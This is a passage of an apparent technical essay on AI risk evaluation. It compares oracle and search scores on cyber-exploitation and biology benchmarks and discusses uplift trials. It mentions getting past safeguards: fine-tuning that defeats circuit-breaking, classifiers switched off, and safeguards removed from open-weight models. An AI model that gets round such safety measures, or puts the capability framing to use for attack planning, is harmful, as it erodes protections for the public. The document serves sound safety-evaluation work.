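Whether a score with supplied information is a fair ceiling depends on where an attacker would get that information. The table sorts the materials from these benchmarks by where an attacker would get them.

| Information supplied | Where an attacker could get it | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Public description of a known flaw | One lookup, once the attacker knows which flaw is relevant | Attacks on systems that nobody has patched yet |
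| Patch and repaired source code | From the developers, after they release the patch | The same attacks by someone who studies the patch |
| Verified attack templates | From public sources, if someone has published them | Ability to adapt a known attack |
| Network map, vulnerable page or location of login details | By exploring the target, or from an insider | Performance after successful exploration |
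| Description of a zero-day flaw | Nowhere, until someone finds the flaw | Ability to exploit a flaw that someone else has found |

The case for using the bound is clearest when the supplied information is a public advisory. Anyone can read the advisory for free, and a capable agent with a search tool can find it in seconds if it knows what to search for, so withholding it would make the test less realistic. For such tasks, the one-day score is a sensible planning figure even when today's search score is much lower.

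How easily the agent can tell what to search for depends on where the attack starts. Some attackers start with an advisory and look for systems that are still vulnerable. They have the description before they choose a target, so the one-day setting matches their position almost exactly. Others start with a particular organisation and have to work out which software it runs and which flaws affect that version. Hexstrike-AI did this for 54% of Yu and colleagues' targets without a knowledge base. The one-day setting skips this step, which agents still often fail, so for attackers of this kind the assessor should report the one-day score beside the score without the description.

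It is also fair to supply a patch if the assumed date is after its release. In open-source projects, the repaired code is public, and anyone can compare it with the old version. An evaluator who withholds the patch because it "gives away the answer" would underestimate attackers who target people with outdated software. Developers of commercial software may release only the repaired program, without its source code. The change is then harder to work out, and a test that supplies a readable patch would overstate what the attacker starts with.

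Like the worked solutions discussed earlier, attack templates are fair to supply only for flaws that have them. Yu and colleagues' 90% is a reasonable ceiling for an attacker who can obtain a verified template for every target. It is too high for the first days after an announcement, when the advisory may be the only document available. The 66% the agent scored when given only the flaw's identifier is a better guide to that period, although a full advisory might have helped it more.

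Maps, page addresses and the location of login details are usually specific to one installation, and no public document contains them. Supplying them can still be useful, because it shows whether an agent that got past exploration could do the rest, and because some actors may already have them. But the result isn't a retrieval ceiling, since perfect search over public documents would not find the supplied information.

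The same benchmark can contain both fair and unfair cases. Of the 110 web flaws in AgentCyberRange, 56 are public one-day flaws, 18 are zero-days, and 36 are artificial flaws that Liu and colleagues inserted. At level 2, the agent gets the page and type of every flaw. An attacker might find much of this in an advisory for the 56 public flaws, but the other 54 had no advisory, so the 33.0% score can't serve as a ceiling on retrieval across the whole set. Evaluators should split such scores by type of flaw before drawing conclusions about deployed agents.

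For a zero-day, the retrieval gap has little meaning because there is no specific document to retrieve. Evaluators can supply only general references and topic guides, so the oracle score shows how much background knowledge helps. Yu and colleagues propose that future tests also give the agent the vulnerable page, the input field and the category of flaw, but no catalogue identifier. That would measure exploitation without relying on published attacks, but the agent would still not have to find the flaw itself, which is often the hardest part.

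Evaluators can underestimate risk if they multiply the chance of finding a flaw by the chance of exploiting a flaw once someone has named it. Yu and colleagues' results show this, though they concern known flaws. Agents identified 53.6% of the flaws and exploited 56.8% after any necessary correction, which gives a product of 30.4%. The table of 250 runs implies that they both identified and exploited 36.4%. The product is too low because the flaws that agents find tend to be the ones they can exploit.

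A better, more direct test is to give the agent the application or its source code with no description, as Wang and colleagues did, and count every new flaw that experts confirm. Like any ordinary test result, the count is a lower bound, and no set of documents can turn it into an upper bound. For zero-days, the safety margin therefore has to come from other evidence, such as how quickly the number of confirmed flaws rises with more computing time and newer models.

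## What supplied information does to biology scores

In cybersecurity, an agent can carry out a whole attack on a computer, and a program can check whether it worked. But much of the work in biology happens at a laboratory bench, so evaluators mostly test a model's answers to questions or its on-screen designs. Supplied documents can raise those scores a lot, but higher scores don't show that anyone could do the laboratory work.

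### A model trained without the knowledge

The closest published case to an oracle comparison in biology is a study of a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the most heavily filtered model, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed roughly 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

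They then tested whether the filtered models could use information they had never learned. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one multiple-choice question from each. The questions were meant to satisfy three criteria:

1. There is a single correct answer, which experts would know without the abstract.
2. Non-experts would find the question hard without the abstract.
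3. Non-experts would find the question trivial with the abstract.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* tested the model closed-book, with only the question in the prompt, and open-book, with the abstract added. The open-book test is a strict oracle, and a blog post about the work likens it to "RAG with perfect retrieval". RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means giving a model search results to read before it answers. Because there was no search condition, the difference between the two scores shows how much the abstract helped the model, not the size of a retrieval gap.

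O'Brien and colleagues show the scores only in a bar chart, without numbers. According to EleutherAI, the filtered model without the abstracts scored close to random chance (25% for questions with four options). With the abstracts, it scored almost as high as the unfiltered model. One abstract per question undid most of the effect of the filtering, though an assessor who had seen only the closed-book score would have had good reason to think the model couldn't help anyone with the subject.

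The small remaining shortfall also affects which documents evaluators should supply. EleutherAI suggests that models may perform best when they combine what they have learned with what they read. If so, a specialised abstract alone isn't quite enough as the gold document for a model that knows little about the field, and evaluators should add a general reference.

Safeguards can also lower an oracle score. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of the filtered models with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. These models resisted answering even when given the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology papers before supplying the abstracts, none of the defences worked. Anyone can download and retrain a model once its developer releases the weights, so the ceiling for such a model should come from a fine-tuned,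 open-book run.

The multiple-choice format also distorts the closed-book score, because successful guesses raise it and make the documents look less useful than they are. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on an existing biology benchmark scores 46%. Three models all correctly answered 405 of its 1,273 questions when they saw only the answer options. Evaluators can check for such guessing with an extra run that omits the question and shows only the options.

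### Reading an answer and planning an experiment

If a non-expert could easily answer a question when given the abstract, the question mainly tests reading. Suppose an abstract reports that a strain of baker's yeast grew fastest at 30 °C, and the question asks at what temperature that strain grows fastest. Someone who knows nothing about yeast could answer it from the abstract. To grow the yeast, they would have to choose a strain, keep other microbes out, notice when a culture was failing and work out why. The abstract helps with very little of this, and a high score on such questions is no evidence that the model could help with it.

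O'Brien and colleagues built their test in a way that makes a high open-book score more likely. Evaluators normally start with a task and look for documents that support it, but they started with a document and had a model write a question that the document answers. Each question therefore needs only one source, and that source should contain the answer. Someone planning an experiment has to combine many papers, some of which disagree or leave out the detail that matters. The design suited the researchers' purpose of testing whether a filtered model can use what it reads, but the score would be a poor upper bound on planning performance.

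Some of the questions may be harder than the criteria imply. Claude was instructed to write for a "PhD-level" open-book test and to require deep understanding and solid background knowledge. A question that requires such knowledge can't be trivial for a non-expert who has only the abstract, so the set may contain both trivial questions and harder ones. Evaluators who reuse the design could give non-experts a sample of the questions along with the abstracts. The questions that the non-experts get wrong would be better tests of a model's reasoning than the rest.

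The effect is also larger when the model knows less to begin with. These models were small and weaker than other open models of similar size. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area and clearly beat experts. As with Cybench, an oracle run on such tests may therefore show almost no benefit from documents, even if a current model badly needed them for a long practical task.

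### Agents that retrieve records and design DNA

Biology tests that require an agent to produce something are more informative than question sets. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a harmless research task. The agent has to count the records in a public collection of virus sequences that match filters such as region, date and length. The paper's benchmark, VirBench, has 120 of these queries, and researchers established the correct counts by hand.

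Six agents attempted every query three times with their usual tools and three times with instructions to use a retrieval tool that Nasri and colleagues built to apply the filters reliably. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Agent | Usual tools | Reliable retrieval tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% | 75.9 points |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% | 67.5 points |
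| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% | 53.1 points |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% | 31.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% | 15.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% | 8.4 points |

VirBench shows more clearly than the cyber studies whether supplied information has lost value over time, because all the agents attempted the same queries. The gain from the reliable tool fell from 32 points for GPT-5.2-pro to 8 for GPT-5.5. Both models scored almost perfectly with the tool, so the gain shrank because GPT-5.5 was much better at retrieving the records without it. Claude Opus 4.7 also gained far less than the older Claude Sonnet 4. An assessor who used Claude Sonnet 4's gain to predict GPT-5.5's would overestimate it by a factor of nine.

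The scores with the reliable tool aren't strict oracle scores, because the agent still had to call the tool correctly and handle its output. GPT-5.2-pro used other sources despite its instructions in 25 of its 360 runs. In the most common remaining error, an agent received the right records and then filtered them again incorrectly. A strict oracle would have supplied the matching records, so the agent would only have had to count them.

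The two conditions also overlapped once, when GPT-5.5 found the new retrieval tool during a run with its usual tools and used it without being told to. This was its only correct run on that query. Evaluators who want to keep such conditions separate have to block the tool in the baseline runs. Nasri and colleagues point out that retrieval is usually the first step in a longer project, and the benchmark tests only that step. A near-perfect score therefore gives an upper bound on how well the agent can find records, but doesn't show what it could do with them.

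*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks, which come closer to laboratory work. In one, the agent divides a DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join. In another, it writes code for a robot that joins such fragments. The third is a design task involving the security checks on DNA orders, and it is dual-use, meaning that the skill has both legitimate and harmful uses.

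Agents did best where published methods exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on fragment design, for which agents had no web search, so it must have known the method already or worked it out. Supplying documents could not have raised that score. The score is also based on few attempts, because the model refused more than half of them and Liu and colleagues corrected the scores for refusals.

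The agents did worst on the dual-use task, for which there is no published method. As with a zero-day vulnerability, evaluators could supply background reading but no document describing the solution. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models apply established methods well and are weaker at solving new problems. That is hard to judge for the strongest models, because GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at this task.

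Liu and colleagues also paid experts to attempt the tasks without AI help, for up to five hours each. On average, the experts scored 0.33 out of 1 on fragment design, 0.20 on the robot task and 0.22 on the dual-use task. Liu and colleagues report that every tested agent did better than the median expert on all three. Some of the experts' errors came from programming, so the comparison partly measures skill at writing Python. A biologist who would normally ask a colleague to write the code might look less capable in this test than in a laboratory.

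For the robot task, Liu and colleagues checked some results in a real laboratory. A human assistant gave the model o4-mini-high the manufacturer's instructions for a DNA assembly kit, photographs of the robot's work surface and the position of each ingredient. The assistant also passed on error messages when the model's code failed to compile. The model corrected the code, and all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

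Supplying the kit instructions resembles oracle retrieval, but the instructions may not explain the model's success. The model succeeded less often in simulation, where Liu and colleagues suspect it didn't always check its code, even though it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, the assistant kept sending error messages back to the model until the code compiled. Measuring what the instructions contributed would require another set of runs with the same photographs and error messages but no instructions.

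### Biology scores in system cards

Developers often publish biology results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. Before using one of these scores to estimate a ceiling, a reader needs to know what the model could look up. The difference between a score without browsing (closed-book) and a score with browsing (search) isn't the retrieval gap.

The effect of supplied information also depends on the type of question. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a biological research model that OpenAI offers only to trusted organisations, lists tests including open-ended protocol questions, laboratory troubleshooting, risk-related knowledge and DNA sequence design. A browsing model might find the answer to a knowledge question in one search, but for a troubleshooting question it may have to diagnose the problem before knowing what to look for.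 Averaging scores across the two types would hide where documents make a difference.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, when the model ran without the Codex harness, or scaffold. Adding Codex would change more than the model's access to documents, so comparing scores with and without it would measure the effect of the whole scaffold. SecureBio also had access to a version of the model without learned refusals, the kind evaluators need for an oracle run on sensitive biology.

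### What a person could do with the same documents

All these scores measure a model working alone or nearly alone. Risk assessors often care more about uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. O'Brien and colleagues therefore qualify their own open-book result. They argue that someone who can connect a model to a search tool that finds harmful information could use the tool directly, so the model probably offers limited uplift.

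Their third criterion strengthens the caveat, because a non-expert who finds a question trivial with the abstract would score about as well as the model on the open-book test. The model's score could therefore rise from 25% to nearly 100% without the model giving that person any advantage.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions for measuring uplift: people working alone with ordinary resources such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They define the uplift ratio as:

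score of people with the model ÷ score of people without it

An oracle comparison requires running each of these conditions twice, once with ordinary search and once with the gold documents. The table uses invented scores to show why.

| | Ordinary search | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 50% |
| Model alone | 40% | 60% |
| Person with model | 45% | 65% |

An evaluator who tested only the model would report a ceiling of 60% and a retrieval gap of 20 points. But a person with the same documents reaches 50% without any model, so most of the danger would come from the documents. When everyone has the documents, the uplift ratio is only 65 ÷ 50, or 1.3.

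With ordinary search, the ratio is 45 ÷ 20, or 2.25. It is higher because the model also helps people find documents, and the gold documents give that help to everyone. The caveat from O'Brien and colleagues is therefore strongest when a person can search as well as the model. A novice who doesn't know the field's vocabulary may not even recognise the right paper.

If the model's search became perfect and the person's search stayed the same, the relevant ratio would be 65 ÷ 20, or 3.25. An assessor who wants an upper estimate of uplift should use this figure and report 1.3 alongside it to show how much the model adds once the documents are available. Calculating either ratio requires testing people as well as the model.

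If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio's denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite ratio as a warning that the model may have enabled something previously impossible. That is sensible for a large study but risky for a small one, because if 8% of people could do a task alone, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 43% of the time.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early human study, compared people who had GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. All participants had to find their own sources, so the study belongs entirely in the ordinary-search column of the table above. It also measured how accurately people answered questions about a process, which they may do well without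 being able to carry the process out.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but had to find the methods and identify the right materials themselves.

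The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore provides no evidence that models helped people finish, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. It counts against a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of an effect that matters for safety.

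The estimate is imprecise because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

On partial progress, however, people with models were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit.

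The trial can't show whether a lack of documents stopped people from finishing, because no group received a complete set of checked instructions. Both groups had the internet, and each person found different pages. Finding information was probably one obstacle, since people with models were more likely to start the tasks, and starting involved researching an approach and choosing materials. But despite their lead at the early steps, they didn't complete the core tasks at a higher rate.

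The DNA assembly task suggests a second obstacle. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although people with models requested materials sooner than the internet group, they were no more likely to request the right ones. A manual could have explained the general method, but somebody would still have had to apply it to the task's particular sequences.

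A third obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. It includes handling cells without contaminating them and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Demonstrations may therefore convey some things that written instructions can't.

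More than half of the trial's internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Anyone may be able to learn some of the knowledge that experts consider tacit by watching a video and practicing enough.

A third group with checked written instructions and demonstration videos, but no model, would help separate these explanations. If that group did much better than the internet group, then much of the difficulty was in finding good instructions. A fourth group with the same material and a model would show what the model adds. Because so few people completed the whole sequence, such a trial would need either many more participants or a measure of progress through the steps.

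Most of the models in the trial came from the first half of 2025, although participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 towards the end. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Heavier users didn't do better at cell culture, so encouraging people to use the models more might not have helped. Newer models or more skilled users could do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

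### Where a biology ceiling is too high or too low

An oracle score can be a fair ceiling on what better retrieval would achieve for work done entirely on a computer, such as designing DNA fragments or writing code for a robot. This holds only if the evaluators supply suitable documents and check the finished product. The score covers only the computer step, and someone would still need the materials and equipment and have to do the rest of the work.

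A ceiling taken from question answering can greatly overstate what a person could do in a laboratory. Completion rates in the trial were low even though participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a novice outside such a study would first have to obtain. Novices may also fail to notice when a model's advice is wrong, whereas an expert might correct it and carry on. A model with a given oracle score could therefore be much more useful to an expert than to a novice.

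Equipment also affects how much a lack of manual skill limits people. In the ABC-Bench experiment, the robot did the liquid handling, and a person only had to set it up and run the code. An assessor who assumes that poor technique will stop everyone could underestimate what a user with such a robot could do. For such a user, the relevant test is how well the model controls the robot when it is given the instructions and receives real error messages.

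The ceiling can be too low if the gold documents describe only how the work should go. Published methods mostly report procedures that succeeded, but someone whose experiment has failed needs to know what the common mistakes look like and how to tell them apart. If the evaluators leave this information out, the model may fail a troubleshooting question it could have answered with an ordinary supplier's guide or a forum discussion, and the evaluators would mistake a gap in their document set for a limit of the model.

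Evaluators can find many of these gaps by watching novices attempt a harmless version of the task and listing what the novices needed to know whenever they got stuck. Hong and colleagues recorded their participants' searches and conversations with models, and similar records would give evaluators a good starting list. The gold set should include videos, with transcripts and still images for a model that can't watch them.

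The list will also contain problems for which nobody can find a source, such as those that need practice, equipment, or an experienced person to look at the result. The evaluators should count these separately, because no retrieval system could supply what is missing. If they account for most of the novices' failures, a high oracle score on written questions is a poor guide to how many people could finish the work.

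## From the oracle score to what a deployed agent could do

A deployed agent has to find its own documents, so its score depends on how often it succeeds. A simple model connects that to the oracle score:

search score = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here *q* is the share of tasks on which search finds a sufficient set of documents, *a* is the agent's success rate on those tasks, and *b* is its success rate on the rest. Evaluators can start by assuming that *a* equals the oracle score and *b* equals the closed-book score.

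In the 50-task example, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2. If search finds a sufficient set on 40% of the tasks (*q* = 0.4), the formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, which matches the search score of 36%. Raising *q* to 0.8 with a better search tool would bring the score to 52%, and perfect search (*q* = 1) would give the oracle's 60%. Each 10-point increase in *q* adds 4 points to the score because *a* and *b* are 40 points apart. The gain would be smaller if the documents helped the agent less.

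The evaluators in this example never measured *q*. They inferred it by rearranging the formula:

q = (search score − b) ÷ (a − b)

With the closed-book and oracle scores filled in, this is the same calculation as Xia's share of the available benefit. That 40% is therefore an estimate of how often search succeeds, but only if both starting assumptions hold.

### Where the simple model misleads

The closed-book score can greatly overestimate *b*, because a failed search may lead an agent away from an answer it already knew. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp-Plus after removing every supporting document from the collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. On average, the models answered 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without a search tool, but only 6.2% when they could search this collection. This is an extreme case, because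 a real search that fails usually still turns up something helpful. But if *b* were 5% in the 50-task example, the same search score would imply that *q* is 56%, not 40%.

Tasks with easily found documents may also be easier to solve, which can make the formula's predictions too high. Suppose the logs show that the agent found a sufficient set on 20 of the 50 tasks and solved 15 of those (75%), and solved 3 of the other 30 (10%). The search score is still 36%. An evaluator using these rates in the formula would predict a score of 62% at *q* = 0.8 and 75% at *q* = 1, yet the oracle run reached only 60%. If the agent also solved 15 of the first 20 tasks when given the gold documents, it solved only 15 of the other 30 (50%). Using 50% for the newly found tasks brings the prediction for *q* = 0.8 back down to 52%. Evaluators should therefore calculate the oracle success rate separately for the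 tasks on which search failed, since better search can raise the score only on those tasks.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, found signs of this effect among six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus. One of them, Tongyi DeepResearch, left 38% of the questions unanswered, mostly because it had filled its context window, and got 84.1% of the rest right. But the other five agents scored well below their usual level on the questions it left unanswered, so even with a larger context window it would probably have done worse on those than on the ones it answered.

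Comparing agents on the same question removes much of this problem. On 366 questions, some of the six agents found at least one document containing the answer and others didn't. Those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Finding the document clearly matters a great deal, but agents that search well may also reason well, so these pooled rates don't describe any single agent. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, found such a document on 59.6% of all the questions. With the pooled rates, the formula gives it a score of 45%, but it scored 38.0%.

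An agent may also need only part of the gold set. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* tested GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions with two search methods. With an embedding retriever, the model found on average 56.7% of the gold documents and answered 45 questions correctly. With command-line tools, it found only 28.0% of them but answered 73 correctly. It found at least one gold document about equally often with both methods, and the command-line tools let it search inside a document for the exact passage. An evaluator who counted only complete sets would have assigned the lower *q* to the method that answered more questions correctly.

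The oracle runs by Liu, Zhu and colleagues also suggest that some of the supporting documents can be enough. GPT-4o answered 87.5% of the questions correctly with all the supporting documents and 87.4% with fewer than half as many, when it was given only those that contained the answer.

Finally, evaluators have to decide what counts as finding a document. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, built an agent whose search tool ranks up to 1,000 documents per query but at first shows excerpts from only five. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the rankings contained 94.7% of the supporting documents, but the agent was shown excerpts from only 73.6%. An agent can't use a document it was never shown, so *q* should count only text that reached the model.

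### How quickly the gap can close

GPT-4.1's oracle score on BrowseComp-Plus was 93.49%, far above its search scores. The table shows how search scores rose as researchers paired newer models with better ways of searching the same documents.

| Model | Search method | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.58% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Embeddings | 35.42% | Chen and colleagues |
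| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.90% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Embeddings | 70.12% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Tuned BM25 with deeper results | 74.6% | Hsu and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Command-line tools | 80.0% | *Beyond Semantic Similarity* |
| GPT-5.5 | Tuned BM25 with deeper results | 83.1% | Hsu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Embeddings, then reranking and short snippets | 94.94% | *CORE* |

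The best search score in the table rose by almost 25 points between 2025 and 2026, and it is now higher than GPT-4.1's oracle score. The new score comes from GPT-5.4, a stronger model that might score higher still with the documents supplied, so it doesn't show that an agent has beaten its own oracle. The research teams also used different models to mark the answers, so small differences between their scores mean little. For example, the original GPT-5 run with BM25 scores 58.3% under Hsu and colleagues' marking.

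Newer models explain only part of the rise. Hsu and colleagues kept GPT-5 and BM25 but adjusted BM25 for long documents, retrieved far more results per query, and let the agent choose which ones to read. The score rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, and the full run's cost fell from about $400 to $95. Replacing an embedding retriever with command-line tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 69.0% to 80.0%. In *CORE*, GPT-5.4 scored 84.70%, 91.45% and 94.94% in three scaffolds that searched the same index. None of these changes required access to the model's weights, so outsiders could make similar changes after a model's release.

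Evaluators also need a new oracle run for each new model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o's oracle score of 87.5% as a common ceiling for their six agents, and they point out that the gap between an agent's score and that ceiling reflects both better retrieval and a change in the model reading the documents. GPT-5.4 has since scored more than 7 points above that ceiling using search alone.

All of these are question-answering tasks, in which an agent that finds the right page has often nearly finished. In a cyberattack or a laboratory project, most of the work may still remain after the agent has the right information, as it did for GPT-4.1 on CyberGym even when it was given the patch. BrowseComp-Plus is therefore evidence of how quickly *q* can rise, but a dangerous task with a low *a* could still have a low score even when *q* reaches 1.

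The benchmark is likely to overestimate even *q*. Every question has verified supporting documents, and *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) calls the collection small compared with what search agents normally face. That paper introduces a harder Wikipedia benchmark, and the GPT-5.4 agent in *CORE* scored only 51.29% on it when searching 6 million articles. The same agent scored 68.42% on 57 questions when searching 553 million web documents.

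Those benchmarks use different questions, so collection size may not explain the whole drop. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* kept the same 100 questions and added unrelated documents. Doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent's accuracy by 13.6 points, and at 400,000 documents it fell to 37.5%. That agent searched the raw files without an index, which becomes slow as a collection grows, so agents with an index may lose less accuracy. When Chen and colleagues expanded their collection to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.36% to 7.11% with embeddings but rose from 3.49% to 5.42% with BM25.

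Recent information is harder for agents to find. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on something published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark, and some concern newly disclosed software flaws. With live web search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on these questions and 72.1% on the older BrowseComp questions. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions don't seem to be inherently harder. Agents probably do better on older topics because the models remember enough about them to guess what to search for. An agent looking for last week's security advisory may therefore do much worse than its score on an established benchmark suggests.

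### Who finds the documents

An expert who already has the right papers or advisories can put them in the prompt. That makes *q* close to 1 however bad the search tool is, so the oracle condition is realistic. An attacker who starts from the public description of a one-day vulnerability is in much the same position, even without expertise. For both, the ordinary search score is too low an estimate of what the agent could do.

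A novice may have the right document on screen and not recognise it. If a novice collected documents by hand and found a sufficient set on only 20% of the 50 tasks, the formula would give a score of 28%. Letting the agent search would raise the score to 36%, but the novice might then not notice when the agent has relied on the wrong source. In laboratory work, a lack of tacit knowledge could stop the novice even when the agent has found every document needed.

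An autonomous agent depends entirely on its own search, and giving it more time may not help much. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested six agents and measured the share of questions on which each found a document containing the answer. After 25 searches, each agent's share was within 4 to 10 percentage points of the highest it would reach. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as correct ones, and most of the extra searches found nothing new. *LiveBrowseComp* offers a possible explanation. More than half of the queries in its tests came from the model's own guesses rather than from anything it had read, so a bad guess could misdirect a whole series of searches.

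Using several different agents can help more than extending one agent's run. GLM 5.1 was the best of those six agents, with 74.1% of the 830 questions correct. Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2%, but was right on 68 questions that GLM 5.1 got wrong. At least one of the two was right on about 82% of the questions. An expert could often tell which answer to trust, but a novice often couldn't.

### Safeguards and restricted sources

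A provider can scan conversations with a classifier, suspend accounts, or train its model to refuse. These safeguards may have the most effect when search succeeds, because a paper on a pathogen is more likely to trigger a classifier than a vague question is.

Suppose safeguards block half of the attempts in which the agent has found the documents and a tenth of the rest, whether or not those attempts would have succeeded. In the 50-task example, the score becomes:

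0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.228

With the safeguards in place, the search score falls from 36% to about 23%, and the oracle score falls from 60% to 30%. Better search would add about 7 points instead of 24. Assessors can rely on the lower figures only for users whom the safeguards cover, and only until someone finds a way around them. Someone running an open-weight or stolen model can remove the safeguards, so the original figures apply to that person.

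Restricted sources limit *q*. If 30% of the 50 tasks need a document from a closed database, an agent searching the public web can't get *q* above 0.7, and its expected score is at most 48%. An insider or a group that has paid for access could still reach 60%. Evaluators can calculate both figures from the same oracle run if they recorded where each gold document came from.

Taking a document off the public web lowers *q* only if the information is hard to find elsewhere. The 57 questions with the 553-million-document collection have 6,695 relevant documents, or about 117 each. Many of these repeat the same facts, which is why GPT-5.4 could answer 68.42% of the questions after finding only 20.44% of the relevant documents. Removing one page would have made almost no difference. Specialised hazardous details probably appear in far fewer places, but evaluators should check this before they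 assume an agent can't find the information in a removed or restricted document.

### Whether to plan for the ceiling

The argument for planning around the oracle score is that search keeps improving after a release, and a developer can't take back open weights. Hsu and colleagues raised GPT-5's score by 16 points by making better use of a decades-old retrieval method. An approval based on the model's first search score would have been out of date within a year.

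METR similarly recommends a safety margin because the developer or malicious outsiders may find ways to improve an agent after the evaluation. In its 2024 experiments, more elaborate prompting, tools and selection of actions raised a GPT-4 agent's score from 30% to 38% on a mixed set of tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant. A margin of 8 points would have been too small for GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus. The tasks and models differ, but the comparison suggests that evaluators shouldn't borrow a margin from general agent tests when a task depends heavily on documents.

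The case against relying on the ceiling is that it leaves out a real obstacle. Knowing which document matters is a large part of expertise, and agents still struggle with recent information and very large collections. Some tasks may have no adequate public document. Overstating the risk may also lead a developer to withhold a model that would have helped defenders. And if ceilings regularly cross the danger threshold without any sign of harm, decision-makers may start to ignore them.

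The disagreement affects a decision only when the threshold lies between the search score and the ceiling. In the 50-task example, a threshold of 30% is already behind the agent, and perfect search wouldn't take it to 70%. With a threshold of 50%, the value of *q* at which the agent would cross it is:

(0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.75

The two sides then have to settle whether search could find a sufficient set on 75% of these tasks while the model is in use, and the answer depends on the threat.

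| Evidence | Supports using the ceiling | Supports a lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What the actor starts with | The right documents, or a clear pointer to them | Only a goal |
| Where the documents are | In many public places | In closed databases, or nowhere |
| Effect of better search tools on the same model | Scores keep rising | Scores stay flat with several strong tools |
| Control after release | Nobody can withdraw the model | The provider can withdraw it or tighten safeguards |

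The logs also help, because they show whether failures came from missing documents. In tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, but Kimi K2.6 had found a document containing the answer in 52% of its failures, compared with fewer than half for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Better search would probably help DeepSeek V4 Pro more, which their search scores alone don't show.

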